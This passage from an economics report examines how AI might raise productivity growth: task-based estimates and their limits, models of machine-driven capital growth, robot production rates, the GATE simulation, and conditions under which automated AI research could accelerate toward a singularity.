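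The council leaves aside AI that could do all human intellectual work. All the estimates it reviewed except Hanson's assume that AI can replace only part of human labour.

### How serious are the formula's limits?

Hulten's theorem applies to small changes, and critics object that AI could be a very large one. Whether this matters depends on how cheap the work becomes and on how readily people use more of it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, people use everything in fixed proportions. At one, they use just enough more of whatever gets cheaper to keep their spending on it the same. Above one, their spending on it rises.

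Take work that initially makes up 10 per cent of costs:

| | Output gain if the work becomes 10% cheaper | Output gain if it becomes 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 1.0% | 9% |
| Elasticity of 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 1.0% | 15% |
| Elasticity of 1 | 1.1% | 26% |
| Elasticity of 2 | 1.1% | 90% |

The formula is almost exactly right in every case for a 10 per cent saving, but for a 90 per cent saving it may be right or may miss nine-tenths of the gain. None of the estimates above assumes savings that large. Even with Aghion and Bunel's inputs, the simple formula gives a gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years and the more exact calculation gives 7 to 9 per cent. So the small-change assumption does not explain why these estimates are low. That assumption would become a serious problem if AI made a large part of today's work almost free.

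The formula also leaves out new products. Someone using it in 1900 to predict the effects of electricity could have counted the savings on lighting and factory power, but not the value of refrigerators or radio. Penn Wharton warns that its projections exclude new products and improvements in quality. Acemoglu replies that some new uses of AI may be harmful, so they could add to GDP without making people better off.

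These projections' most important omission is probably AI's effect on research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of an invention that raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, and the task formula treats AI in much the same way. Aghion and Bunel accept that AI could permanently raise growth by helping researchers produce ideas, but they leave this out of their figures because its size is so uncertain.

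The low estimates also share much of their evidence. Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and an International Monetary Fund study of Europe all assume that AI will be cost-effective in 23 per cent of exposed tasks, a figure that comes from the same study of computer vision. If that figure is too low, all three estimates are too low.

### Which inputs are out of date?

It is still reasonable to expect small gains over ten years. Adoption is likely to be slow, workers who save time on a task do not always produce more, and gains from a short experiment may not carry over to a whole job. Acemoglu also estimated the effects over a decade of AI that helps with some tasks, so evidence about machines that could do every job would not contradict him.

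However, progress since 2024 has made at least one of his inputs outdated. The estimate that 20 per cent of tasks are exposed comes from a study in 2023, when people mostly used language models to answer questions and write short pieces of text or code. Companies now sell AI agents that can carry out a series of actions on a computer to reach a goal, so more office work is exposed. The 20 per cent estimate now looks too low, though the true share may not be as high as 60 per cent because many jobs involve physical work.

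The 23 per cent figure is also out of date, at least as a measure of where AI would be profitable, because it leaves out falling costs. It is more plausible as a guess about how much of this work firms will actually hand to AI by the mid-2030s. There is less reason to change the 27 per cent saving. More capable systems should save more time, but they are also now used for harder work.

Replacing only the exposed and profitable shares with Aghion and Bunel's values gives a TFP gain of 0.46 points a year. With the extra investment that higher TFP brings, labour productivity would grow about 0.75 points a year faster. This estimate is rough, and it is probably somewhat high because it uses the 60 per cent exposure figure. But it is about six times what Acemoglu's original inputs imply, and large enough to bring labour productivity growth close to its rate in the computer revival.

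No choice of inputs, however, makes the formula produce explosive growth. Suppose AI does every task within ten years and labour costs fall to nothing. Because labour is 57 per cent of costs, the formula gives a gain of 57 per cent, or 4.6 per cent a year over the decade. Even if the economy used all the savings to produce more, output would grow by about 133 per cent, or 8.8 per cent a year. The calculation counts only the savings from making existing work cheaper, so it leaves out the possibility that output from machines could go into building more machines.

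## What would happen to growth if machines did the production?

Growth could become several times faster, because the economy could expand its workforce by building machines instead of waiting for people to grow up and take jobs. How much faster depends mostly on how much each machine produces and how much of that output goes into building more machines.

### Why extra machines are not enough today

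Suppose an economy has $300 billion of capital and produces $100 billion a year, a ratio close to that of the US. Each year it invests 20 per cent of its output, or $20 billion, and 5 per cent of its capital, or $15 billion, wears out. The capital stock therefore grows by $5 billion, or 1.7 per cent.

If the number of workers and the technology stay the same, this growth slows and eventually stops, because each new machine has fewer people to operate it. With a weight of 0.38 on capital, as in the growth accounting for 2025, doubling the capital stock to $600 billion would raise output by only 30 per cent, to $130 billion. Investment would then be $26 billion a year, but $30 billion of capital would wear out each year, so the economy could not maintain that much capital. Growth would stop when capital reached about $477 billion and output about $119 billion.

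Actual economies keep growing because the workforce expands and technology makes each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts this productivity growth at about 2 per cent a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. More productive workers can use more machines, so capital grows along with output.

### When machines can replace workers

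If machines do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Output is then A × capital, where A is the yearly output from each unit of capital, and

growth = s × A − d

Here s is the share of output that the economy invests, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. In the example, A is one third, so growth is 0.20 × ⅓ − 0.05, or 1.7 per cent a year. That is the same rate as before, but it no longer falls over time. If each dollar of capital produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 15 per cent, and the economy would grow by half in less than three years instead of 24.

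The share invested matters as much as A. These are the growth rates with d at 5 per cent:

| Yearly output per $1 of capital | 20% invested | 50% invested | 80% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 1.7% | 11.7% | 21.7% |
| $0.50 | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| $1.00 | 15% | 45% | 75% |

Automation does not guarantee fast growth. If a robot takes over each worker's job, the economy produces the same output with slightly more capital, so output per unit of capital (A) falls a little. If 20 per cent of output is invested, growth stops when A falls to 0.25, because new investment then only replaces capital that wears out.

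However, cheap robots could raise A by letting firms use more labour with each machine. A factory that now runs one shift a day could run three. Tripling the labour for each machine would roughly double output, according to the growth-accounting weights, and so raise A from one third to two thirds before counting the cost of the robots. A would also rise if the economy built more machine tools and fewer houses, which produce little each year for what they cost.

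Better technology also raises A, so growth accelerates. Output then grows superexponentially, but without a singularity, in which it would become infinite in finite time. If A started at one and improved by 2 per cent a year, annual growth would rise from 15 to 30 per cent in about 28 years.

Machines don't have to match people at everything to drive growth by themselves. Trammell and Korinek show that capital can do this if its elasticity of substitution with labour is above one and the machines are productive enough. The evidence they cite puts today's elasticity at one or below.

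Machines could also drive growth if they replaced people only in the industries that make machines and buildings. The capital stock would then grow quickly, but consumption might not. In one version of the model, consumer goods still need human labour, and consumption grows at α times the rate of capital. If α is 0.38 and capital grows by 15 per cent a year, consumption grows by 5.7 per cent.

### Wages, saving and the pace of automation

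In most of these models, labour's share of income falls towards zero as machines multiply. Wages can still rise if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, because having more machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages may stagnate, or even fall if investors move capital from the equipment people use into robots.

These changes affect growth partly through saving. Trammell and Korinek cite research showing that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital income. A shift of income towards capital could therefore raise s. But higher interest rates could raise or lower saving, so the net effect is uncertain.

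Wages also affect how soon automation happens. If someone can build machines that do all human work, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point even if AI improves slowly. This is a good argument that full automation would eventually be profitable, but it doesn't show when.

A 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh models the years before automation is complete. If AI learns new tasks faster than firms can build the machines to do them, some people keep doing work that machines could also do, and an extra machine adds to output in the same way as an extra worker. In Trammell and Korinek's summary, an economy that stays in this position grows as if machines could already do everything. How fast it can build machines then limits its growth.

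Korinek and Suh find that wages rise at first, as people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, then fall and settle at a low level. Trammell and Korinek accept the initial rise but think the later fall depends on how the transition happens.

### Hanson's growth rate of 45 per cent

Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* contains one of the earliest calculations of how growth would change if machines did the production. He treated computers as a separate form of capital because their price had been falling much faster than other prices. In his model, computers at first make workers more productive. When they become cheap enough, firms also buy them to replace workers.

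Ordinary growth in the model depends on general technology improving by 1 per cent a year, population growing by 1.5 per cent and computer prices halving every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 per cent a year. Labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. Growth before computers can replace people is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent

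Once they can, computers take over labour's weight, so theirs rises from 0.02 to 0.27:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent

World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. (The 45 per cent is a continuously compounded rate, equal to about 57 per cent from one year to the next.)

Nearly all of this fast growth comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, the second formula would give 4.3 per cent, no faster than growth before machines replaced anyone. Hanson's result therefore requires the price of machine labour, including everything robots need besides chips, to keep halving every two years.

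Hanson called his estimate conservative because he assumed diminishing returns even when all inputs grow together, and kept technological progress at a fixed rate. But he also assumed that firms could produce any amount of new capital instantly, which ignores the time it takes to build factories, and that this capital would never wear out. Both assumptions make growth faster.

### How quickly could machines build more machines?

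*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses government data to estimate the fastest rate at which all US industries could grow together if machines did the work. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), combined input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. His calculation accounts for thousands of relationships between industries. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and the makers of machinery need steel.

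The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, keeps today's production methods and adds the cost of replacing workers. It assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and can work almost continuously. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. One server, with the data centre around it, costs about $425,000 and does the thinking of more than a hundred workers. That number of workers is much less certain than the figures for the robot, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain vary by a factor of 10,000.

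If the economy reinvested everything it produced, output would double every 1.2 years with factories running as hard as they could in a national emergency, and every nine months with factories running all the time. These figures allow for costlier mining and an average delay of six months before new buildings come into use. With a plausible amount of consumption, the doubling times would be 2.2 and 1.2 years. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, output would still double in just over two years at today's factory hours, assuming full reinvestment and no delays.

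*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* reports that other work assuming full automation points to a similar speed. That work includes a 2025 study of the "industrial explosion" by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

Binder attributes the speed mainly to reinvestment. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building more factories would be of little use today because there would be nobody to staff them. If robots could do the work, more factories would be worth building, so investment could rise far above its present share of output.

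It is less clear whether investment would rise that far. Readers of the technical version asked who would buy all the extra output if people did not want a new car every other day. One reply was that countries might use it in an arms race. Binder expects competition to force owners to reinvest, because those who consumed more would soon fall behind. That is plausible for rival governments and companies, but competitive pressure, unlike a steel mill's output, isn't a physical limit, and people might prefer to work less and consume more.

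His figures also measure physical output rather than GDP. If an economy doubled its production of steel and machine tools every year, their prices would fall, so these goods would count for less in real GDP. GDP could therefore grow more slowly than the number of machines.

### Starting from today's economy

The US could not start doubling its output every year as soon as AI became capable enough, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how quickly the US could shift to making more of them without reducing anyone's current consumption. It uses energy output as a proxy for the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build.

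If half of output is invested and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years (about 17 per cent growth a year) and doubles again in the next 2.3 years (35 per cent a year). If 30 per cent is invested and the delay is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years (about 11 per cent a year). These results assume that factories run day and night and that AI and robots can already do every job.

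Even the slowest of these rates is five or six times the current US rate, so growth could be much faster after full automation even if people didn't reinvest everything. Growth above 30 per cent would require investment well above today's level, or better technology.

Chips may be harder to scale up than these averages suggest. One commenter on the first part argued that extra spending might not expand chip production quickly, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. The reply was that chips would be a small part of total capital and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times, but that the tables could still hide a shortage of advanced chips inside a broader industry.

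### What robot factories are doing now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, takes a more direct approach by counting the robots that factories already make.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
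| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robots are the smallest category and the fastest growing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing rather than work. Growth is only about 9 per cent a year for robotic arms, which have done useful factory work for decades.

A sudden rise in demand could change this. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before wartime mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. From cases like this, Denain and Rivière estimate that production of arms, drones and wheeled robots could double every 10 to 16 months if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

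New factories would still take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months, but similar projects in the West usually take two years or more. Humanoids also need precision gears at their joints, and the world makes enough of some types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

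Binder calculates that a robot working around the clock replaces about four people. Ten million robots a year would therefore add the equivalent of 40 million workers, a large number for one country but only about 1 per cent of the world's workforce.

These estimates leave out robots that build other robots, so they may be too low for later years. But fast growth in one product is limited evidence of how fast the whole economy could grow. Robot makers can double production quickly because the rest of the economy supplies their steel, electricity and chips, much as the outside world supplied Guyana's oil industry. For the whole economy to double, those suppliers would have to double their output too.

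### The GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a simulation from Epoch AI, calculates how fast AI improves and how much people invest in it, which the simpler models take as given. In the model, investment pays for more AI chips, better chips and better software. These determine which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers the economy can run. The AI workers raise output, part of which goes back into AI and other capital. The model also includes the extra cost of expanding quickly.

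In the model's default simulation, world growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, but growth above 30 per cent requires automating about 50 to 70 per cent of them (Potlogea and Ho, *AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025). Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's developers, were surprised that growth sped up so early, because the model treats every task as essential.

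A rough calculation with the model's default elasticity of substitution, about 0.6, shows how this can happen. If AI provides unlimited labour for 30 per cent of tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the other 70 per cent, the economy's effective supply of labour rises at most 2.5-fold, or 20 per cent a year if spread over five years. This source of growth would run out if automation stayed at 30 per cent, so rapid growth continues only while AI keeps taking over new tasks.

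The default simulation put growth at 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely to be right. They tested three changes that might slow growth:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks.
- People whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

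With all three changes, growth is 12 per cent when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks. That is close to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30 per cent at around full automation.

The model's least realistic result is its level of investment. In the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, one of the largest commitments at the time, was a fiftieth of that. Adding the first two changes lowers the figure to about 15 per cent of world output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, including expected regulation and doubts about robotics, but cannot say which matters most. They take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

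A simpler explanation is that the model makes investment in AI too profitable. Either way, the gap makes GATE a poor guide to when growth might speed up, because much of the growth it predicts comes from that investment. The gap matters less for estimating how fast the economy would grow after a given amount of automation.

Potlogea and Ho note that GATE leaves out several things that would slow growth, including the time firms take to adopt new technology, the robots needed for manual work, and companies that limit output to keep prices high. It also leaves out growth in total factor productivity, which would speed it up. They reject near-certainty about whether explosive growth will happen, in either direction.

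### Increasing returns

In the simple formula, output doubles when capital doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that output could more than double, because a larger workforce of AI systems would also produce more ideas for every factory to use. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Suppose s is 20 per cent, d is 5 per cent and A starts at one. The table shows how fast capital grows if doubling it raises output by slightly less than double, exactly double or slightly more:

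| Size of the capital stock | Output rises by 87% | Output doubles | Output rises by 114% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 8 times as large | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| 1,000 times as large | 5% | 15% | 35% |

At 15 per cent a year, capital takes about 15 years to grow eightfold and about 50 to grow a thousandfold. Slightly diminishing returns would still allow growth above 10 per cent for many years. The "knife-edge" objection to explosive growth is therefore a much stronger criticism of long-run forecasts than of forecasts for the first decade after full automation.

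Erdil and Besiroglu also argue, as Potlogea and Ho summarise it, that growth could pass 30 per cent even with constant rather than increasing returns, if the number of AI workers rose fast enough. In the simple formula, with 20 per cent of output invested, that would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.75 a year, about five times as much as today.

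## What would happen to growth if AI did the research?

If AI systems took over AI research, each improvement would give the next round of research a larger workforce. Progress in AI could then keep accelerating without extra people or chips, but only if the workforce grew faster than the research got harder. Current estimates suggest these two rates would be close. GDP growth might not speed up as much, because it also depends on how much other work AI can do.

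### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Economists describe invention with an idea production function. A common version, based on work by Charles Jones in the 1990s, is

growth rate of technology = c × R ÷ Tʰ

Here R is research effort, T is the level of technology, c is a constant and h measures how quickly research gets harder. If h is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. If h is one, the growth rate they produce halves each time technology doubles.

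For the growth rate to stay constant, R must grow as fast as Tʰ, which grows h times as fast as technology itself. Therefore

growth of technology = r × growth of research effort, where r = 1 ÷ h

The number r is the return to research: how many times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 0.5, technology that improves by 1 per cent a year needs 2 per cent more research every year. Without the extra researchers, growth would fade gradually, reaching half its old rate once technology had improved by 41 per cent. (Researchers working at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work, which lowers r.)

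*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It then divides the growth rate of technology by that effort to estimate research productivity.

| | Research effort | Research productivity | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | rose 23-fold | fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year | 0.3 |
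| Computer chips since the early 1970s | rose 18-fold | fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year | 5 |

Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold while the growth it produced fell by nearly half. At that rate, the US has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Chip research got harder even faster than research in the economy as a whole, yet its return was far higher. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled only about four times. Because extra research can still be very productive in a field where ideas are becoming much harder to find, the low return for the whole economy is not a reliable guide to AI research.

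### The threshold for accelerating progress

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. The size of their workforce is

effective research workforce = computing power × software efficiency

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Similarly, in Kremer's model, better technology supported a larger population.

Under the idea production function, this leads to acceleration when r is above one. Each unit of research adds the same amount to Tʰ, no matter when it is done, so doubling the total research ever done roughly doubles Tʰ and multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. With a fixed number of chips, the workforce also grows by a factor of 2ʳ. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so it takes less time only if the workforce has more than doubled, which means 2ʳ must be greater than two.

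The table compares two cases in which the first doubling of total research takes a year. Each doubling makes the workforce 2.5 times as large in the first case (r = 1.3) and 1.6 times as large in the second (r = 0.7). For simplicity, the workforce grows only at the end of each round.

| Round | Research needed | Workforce, above the threshold | Months taken | Workforce, below the threshold | Months taken |
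|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 19 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 23 |
| 5 | 16 | 39 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 29 |

Above the threshold, each round takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. As the rounds continue, the total time approaches five years but never exceeds it, so the model has a singularity. Below the threshold, each round takes 25 per cent longer than the one before. Software still becomes about ten times as efficient in just over eight years, but progress keeps slowing unless someone adds more chips.

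This model covers growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How much the date depends on r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects estimates of the return to software research. The last column below, added here, shows the time to a singularity under the same simple model, assuming a fixed number of chips and a first round of one year.

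| Field | Estimate of r | Range | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never |
| AI software, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 21 years |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 8 years |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 6 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 2 years |

The central estimates are all fairly close to one, but they imply anything from two years to never. Only the range for language models lies entirely above the threshold. The estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research and had more computing power every year, so they may not apply to AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips.

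Just above the threshold, acceleration is very slow. With r at 1.07, each round is only about 5 per cent shorter than the last. The pace of progress would take more than ten years to double, and by then software would be about 40,000 times as efficient as at the start. Some limit on software efficiency could easily stop the process before then. Crossing the threshold is therefore only weak evidence that an explosion is imminent.

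### Feedback between fields of research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an "innovation network" of many research sectors, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and faster chips would let AI companies run more AI researchers. Besides this technological feedback loop, there is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research.

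Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes "explosive", in the sense of superexponential, when the combined strength of the two loops outweighs diminishing returns.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write this condition for AI. It uses a square table, or matrix, to record how much faster one input, such as software, would accumulate if there were 1 per cent more of another, such as training chips, for every pair of inputs. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above one.

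A network can accelerate when software research alone would not. Suppose, for example, that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of chip research, and the numbers of chips and human researchers are fixed. In software, h is 1.25, so r is 0.8, below the threshold. In chip research, h is 0.2, as Bloom and his co-authors estimated.

Suppose chips get 1 per cent faster and software gets 4 per cent more efficient. The AI workforce then grows by about 5 per cent, which is just enough to keep software improving at a steady rate (4 × 1.25 = 5). Because AI does 5 per cent of chip research, total chip research effort rises by about 0.25 per cent. Steady progress in chips needs a rise of only 0.2 per cent, so chip progress accelerates, which in turn speeds up software research. If AI did less than 4 per cent of chip research, this feedback would be too weak to sustain an acceleration.

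The economic loop adds to this because the number of chips is not fixed. If better AI brings in more revenue, companies can buy more chips to train AI, test ideas and run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can work inside a single company. An AI developer can double its computing power by taking a larger share of the world's spending, without any noticeable rise in GDP. But AI companies currently pay for most of their expansion with investors' money rather than revenue, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect.

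### A singularity within six years?

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks need not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

The six years begin when AI can do all software research, which is a demanding starting point, so the result is not a forecast for 2032. The 5 per cent elsewhere is a small share, but the chip example shows that a small share can determine whether progress accelerates at all.

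The initial growth rate matters just as much. In the earlier formula, the time to a singularity is 1 ÷ (ε × initial growth rate), where ε measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the level already reached. If AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, a singularity arrives in six years with an ε of only 0.15, and in 18 years with an ε of 0.05. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year would need more than 300 years even with an ε of 0.15. A simulation that starts from the recent pace of AI progress can therefore produce a singularity within years, while models of the whole economy with similar feedback may put it centuries away.

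Most of the acceleration in such a model comes near the end. The growth rate has only doubled halfway to the singularity, and it reaches ten times its starting value when nine-tenths of the time has passed. The early data would look much the same whether growth was heading for a singularity or about to level off, so the predicted date depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check in advance.

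### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

AI companies report large gains. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 alongside its model Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reports that by the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were each adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

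None of these figures measures research progress directly. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected them, think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. Eight times as much code may not contain eight times as many good ideas. OpenAI's share could grow 100-fold and still be small if it started near zero.

Other evidence suggests smaller or more uneven gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. But people are poor judges of such gains. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, AI made experienced programmers slower, though they believed it had made them faster.

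AI models now generally do better on well-defined optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours to solve them, but they often fail at complex debugging. Their ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

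### Are the current loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues use this evidence to estimate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one score. Their condition has three parts:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better software > 1

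They put the return to research at about one, because AI software became roughly three times as efficient each year while research staff and computing power also roughly tripled each year. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent (continuously compounded).

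The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was little sign that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, the gain is about 9 per cent a point. For a gain of 15 per cent a point, AI would have to make them eleven times as productive. With the smaller gains in METR's survey, the gain would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

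This reading of the evidence is reasonable but fragile, because the return to research relies on a 2024 estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of ten times. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point. The gain of 9 per cent would then meet the threshold, but the gain of 2 to 4 per cent would not.

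The calculation also assumes that total research effort rises as much as engineers' productivity. Much of the cost of AI research is computing power for experiments, so making people four times as productive probably raises total effort by less than four times. On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are getting stronger, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

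### More efficient AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli argues that the usual threshold combines two separate conditions, one on capability and one on efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly enough, and neither can make up for the other.

Progress eventually slows if only AI's efficiency or only its capability improves. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, but the number of people available for the rest stays fixed. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow.

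In Tadepalli's central estimates, a doubling of total research effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency and 3.45 doublings of capability. He measures capability as the most research that people and AI could do together if computing power were unlimited. Both figures need to be above one. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of his simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle.

The efficiency figure is low because AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. But the four studies behind it imply annual improvements ranging from 9 per cent to more than a tripling. Of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, 85 per cent meet both conditions, while none in the slowest fifth do.

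In the simulations, 49 per cent of runs meet both conditions. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover published estimates, which are weak. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which could be a major constraint.

The capability figure may be too optimistic. It is based on METR's tests, in which the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. At that pace, the work left to people would shrink by more than 90 per cent a year. This is hard to believe of actual research, where tasks are often less clearly defined than in a test.

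Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much today's AI helps with research that still depends heavily on people, while Tadepalli estimates where recent trends would lead once AI did most of the work. Both could be right, because the loop could be too weak to sustain itself now and become strong enough later.

### Can each round keep getting shorter?

Ord shows that a singularity also requires the generation time, which is the length of each round of improvement, to fall towards zero. If building a new AI system always takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds can fit into any finite period, so there can be no singularity, no matter how much each system improves on the last.

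He thinks such a minimum is likely. Researchers can change the software tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better training method takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips may take decades. With such a minimum, progress would accelerate as AI took over from people, settle at a fast but constant rate, and eventually level off near some limit.

How much this matters depends on the minimum length of a round. In the above-threshold example, a one-month minimum would not take effect until after the twelfth round, more than four and a half years from the start. Software would by then be about 60,000 times as efficient, so avoiding a singularity would make little practical difference. If the minimum were six months, the acceleration would end after about three years, with software 39 times as efficient. Software would still improve 2.5-fold every six months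 after that.

Most models that forecast a singularity assume continuous improvement, so they leave out this minimum. That alone makes their exact dates unreliable, although the rapid acceleration they predict before those dates could still happen.

### From faster AI progress to faster GDP growth

All these thresholds concern progress in AI, and GDP will accelerate too only if that progress helps with work that people pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI do AI research, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

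Suppose software efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, but each doubling adds only half as much as the one before to AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy. AI research would accelerate, but AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy would rise at a steady pace.

There is little sign yet that AI has had a broad effect. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

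AI could also raise GDP growth by doing research in other fields, such as medicine and manufacturing. The return of 0.3 for the whole US economy gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the AI research workforce triples every year. If AI does 5 per cent of the research in other fields, its growth raises total research effort there by about 5.5 per cent a year, which eventually adds about 1.8 percentage points to yearly TFP growth. If AI does all of the research, TFP grows by more than 30 per cent a year. The effect of the same AI progress could therefore range from a revival like the one computers brought to explosive growth, depending on how much other research AI can take over.

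If AI increased research effort tenfold throughout the economy and effort then stayed at that level, TFP growth would jump from 1 per cent a year to about 10 per cent. It would fall to 5 per cent after about three years and 2.5 per cent after ten, as the easier ideas ran out. TFP would by then have risen by about 56 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent at the old rate. An economy could therefore grow by half within a decade without any self-sustaining acceleration, provided that AI could do research in every field and firms could use the results as quickly as they arrived.

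## How far would the remaining human tasks and physical limits slow growth?

A small set of tasks that only people can do would eventually slow growth, but output could rise several-fold first. The speed of that rise would depend on how quickly machines took over the other tasks. Scarce energy, slow experiments and legal restrictions could limit growth in much the same way.

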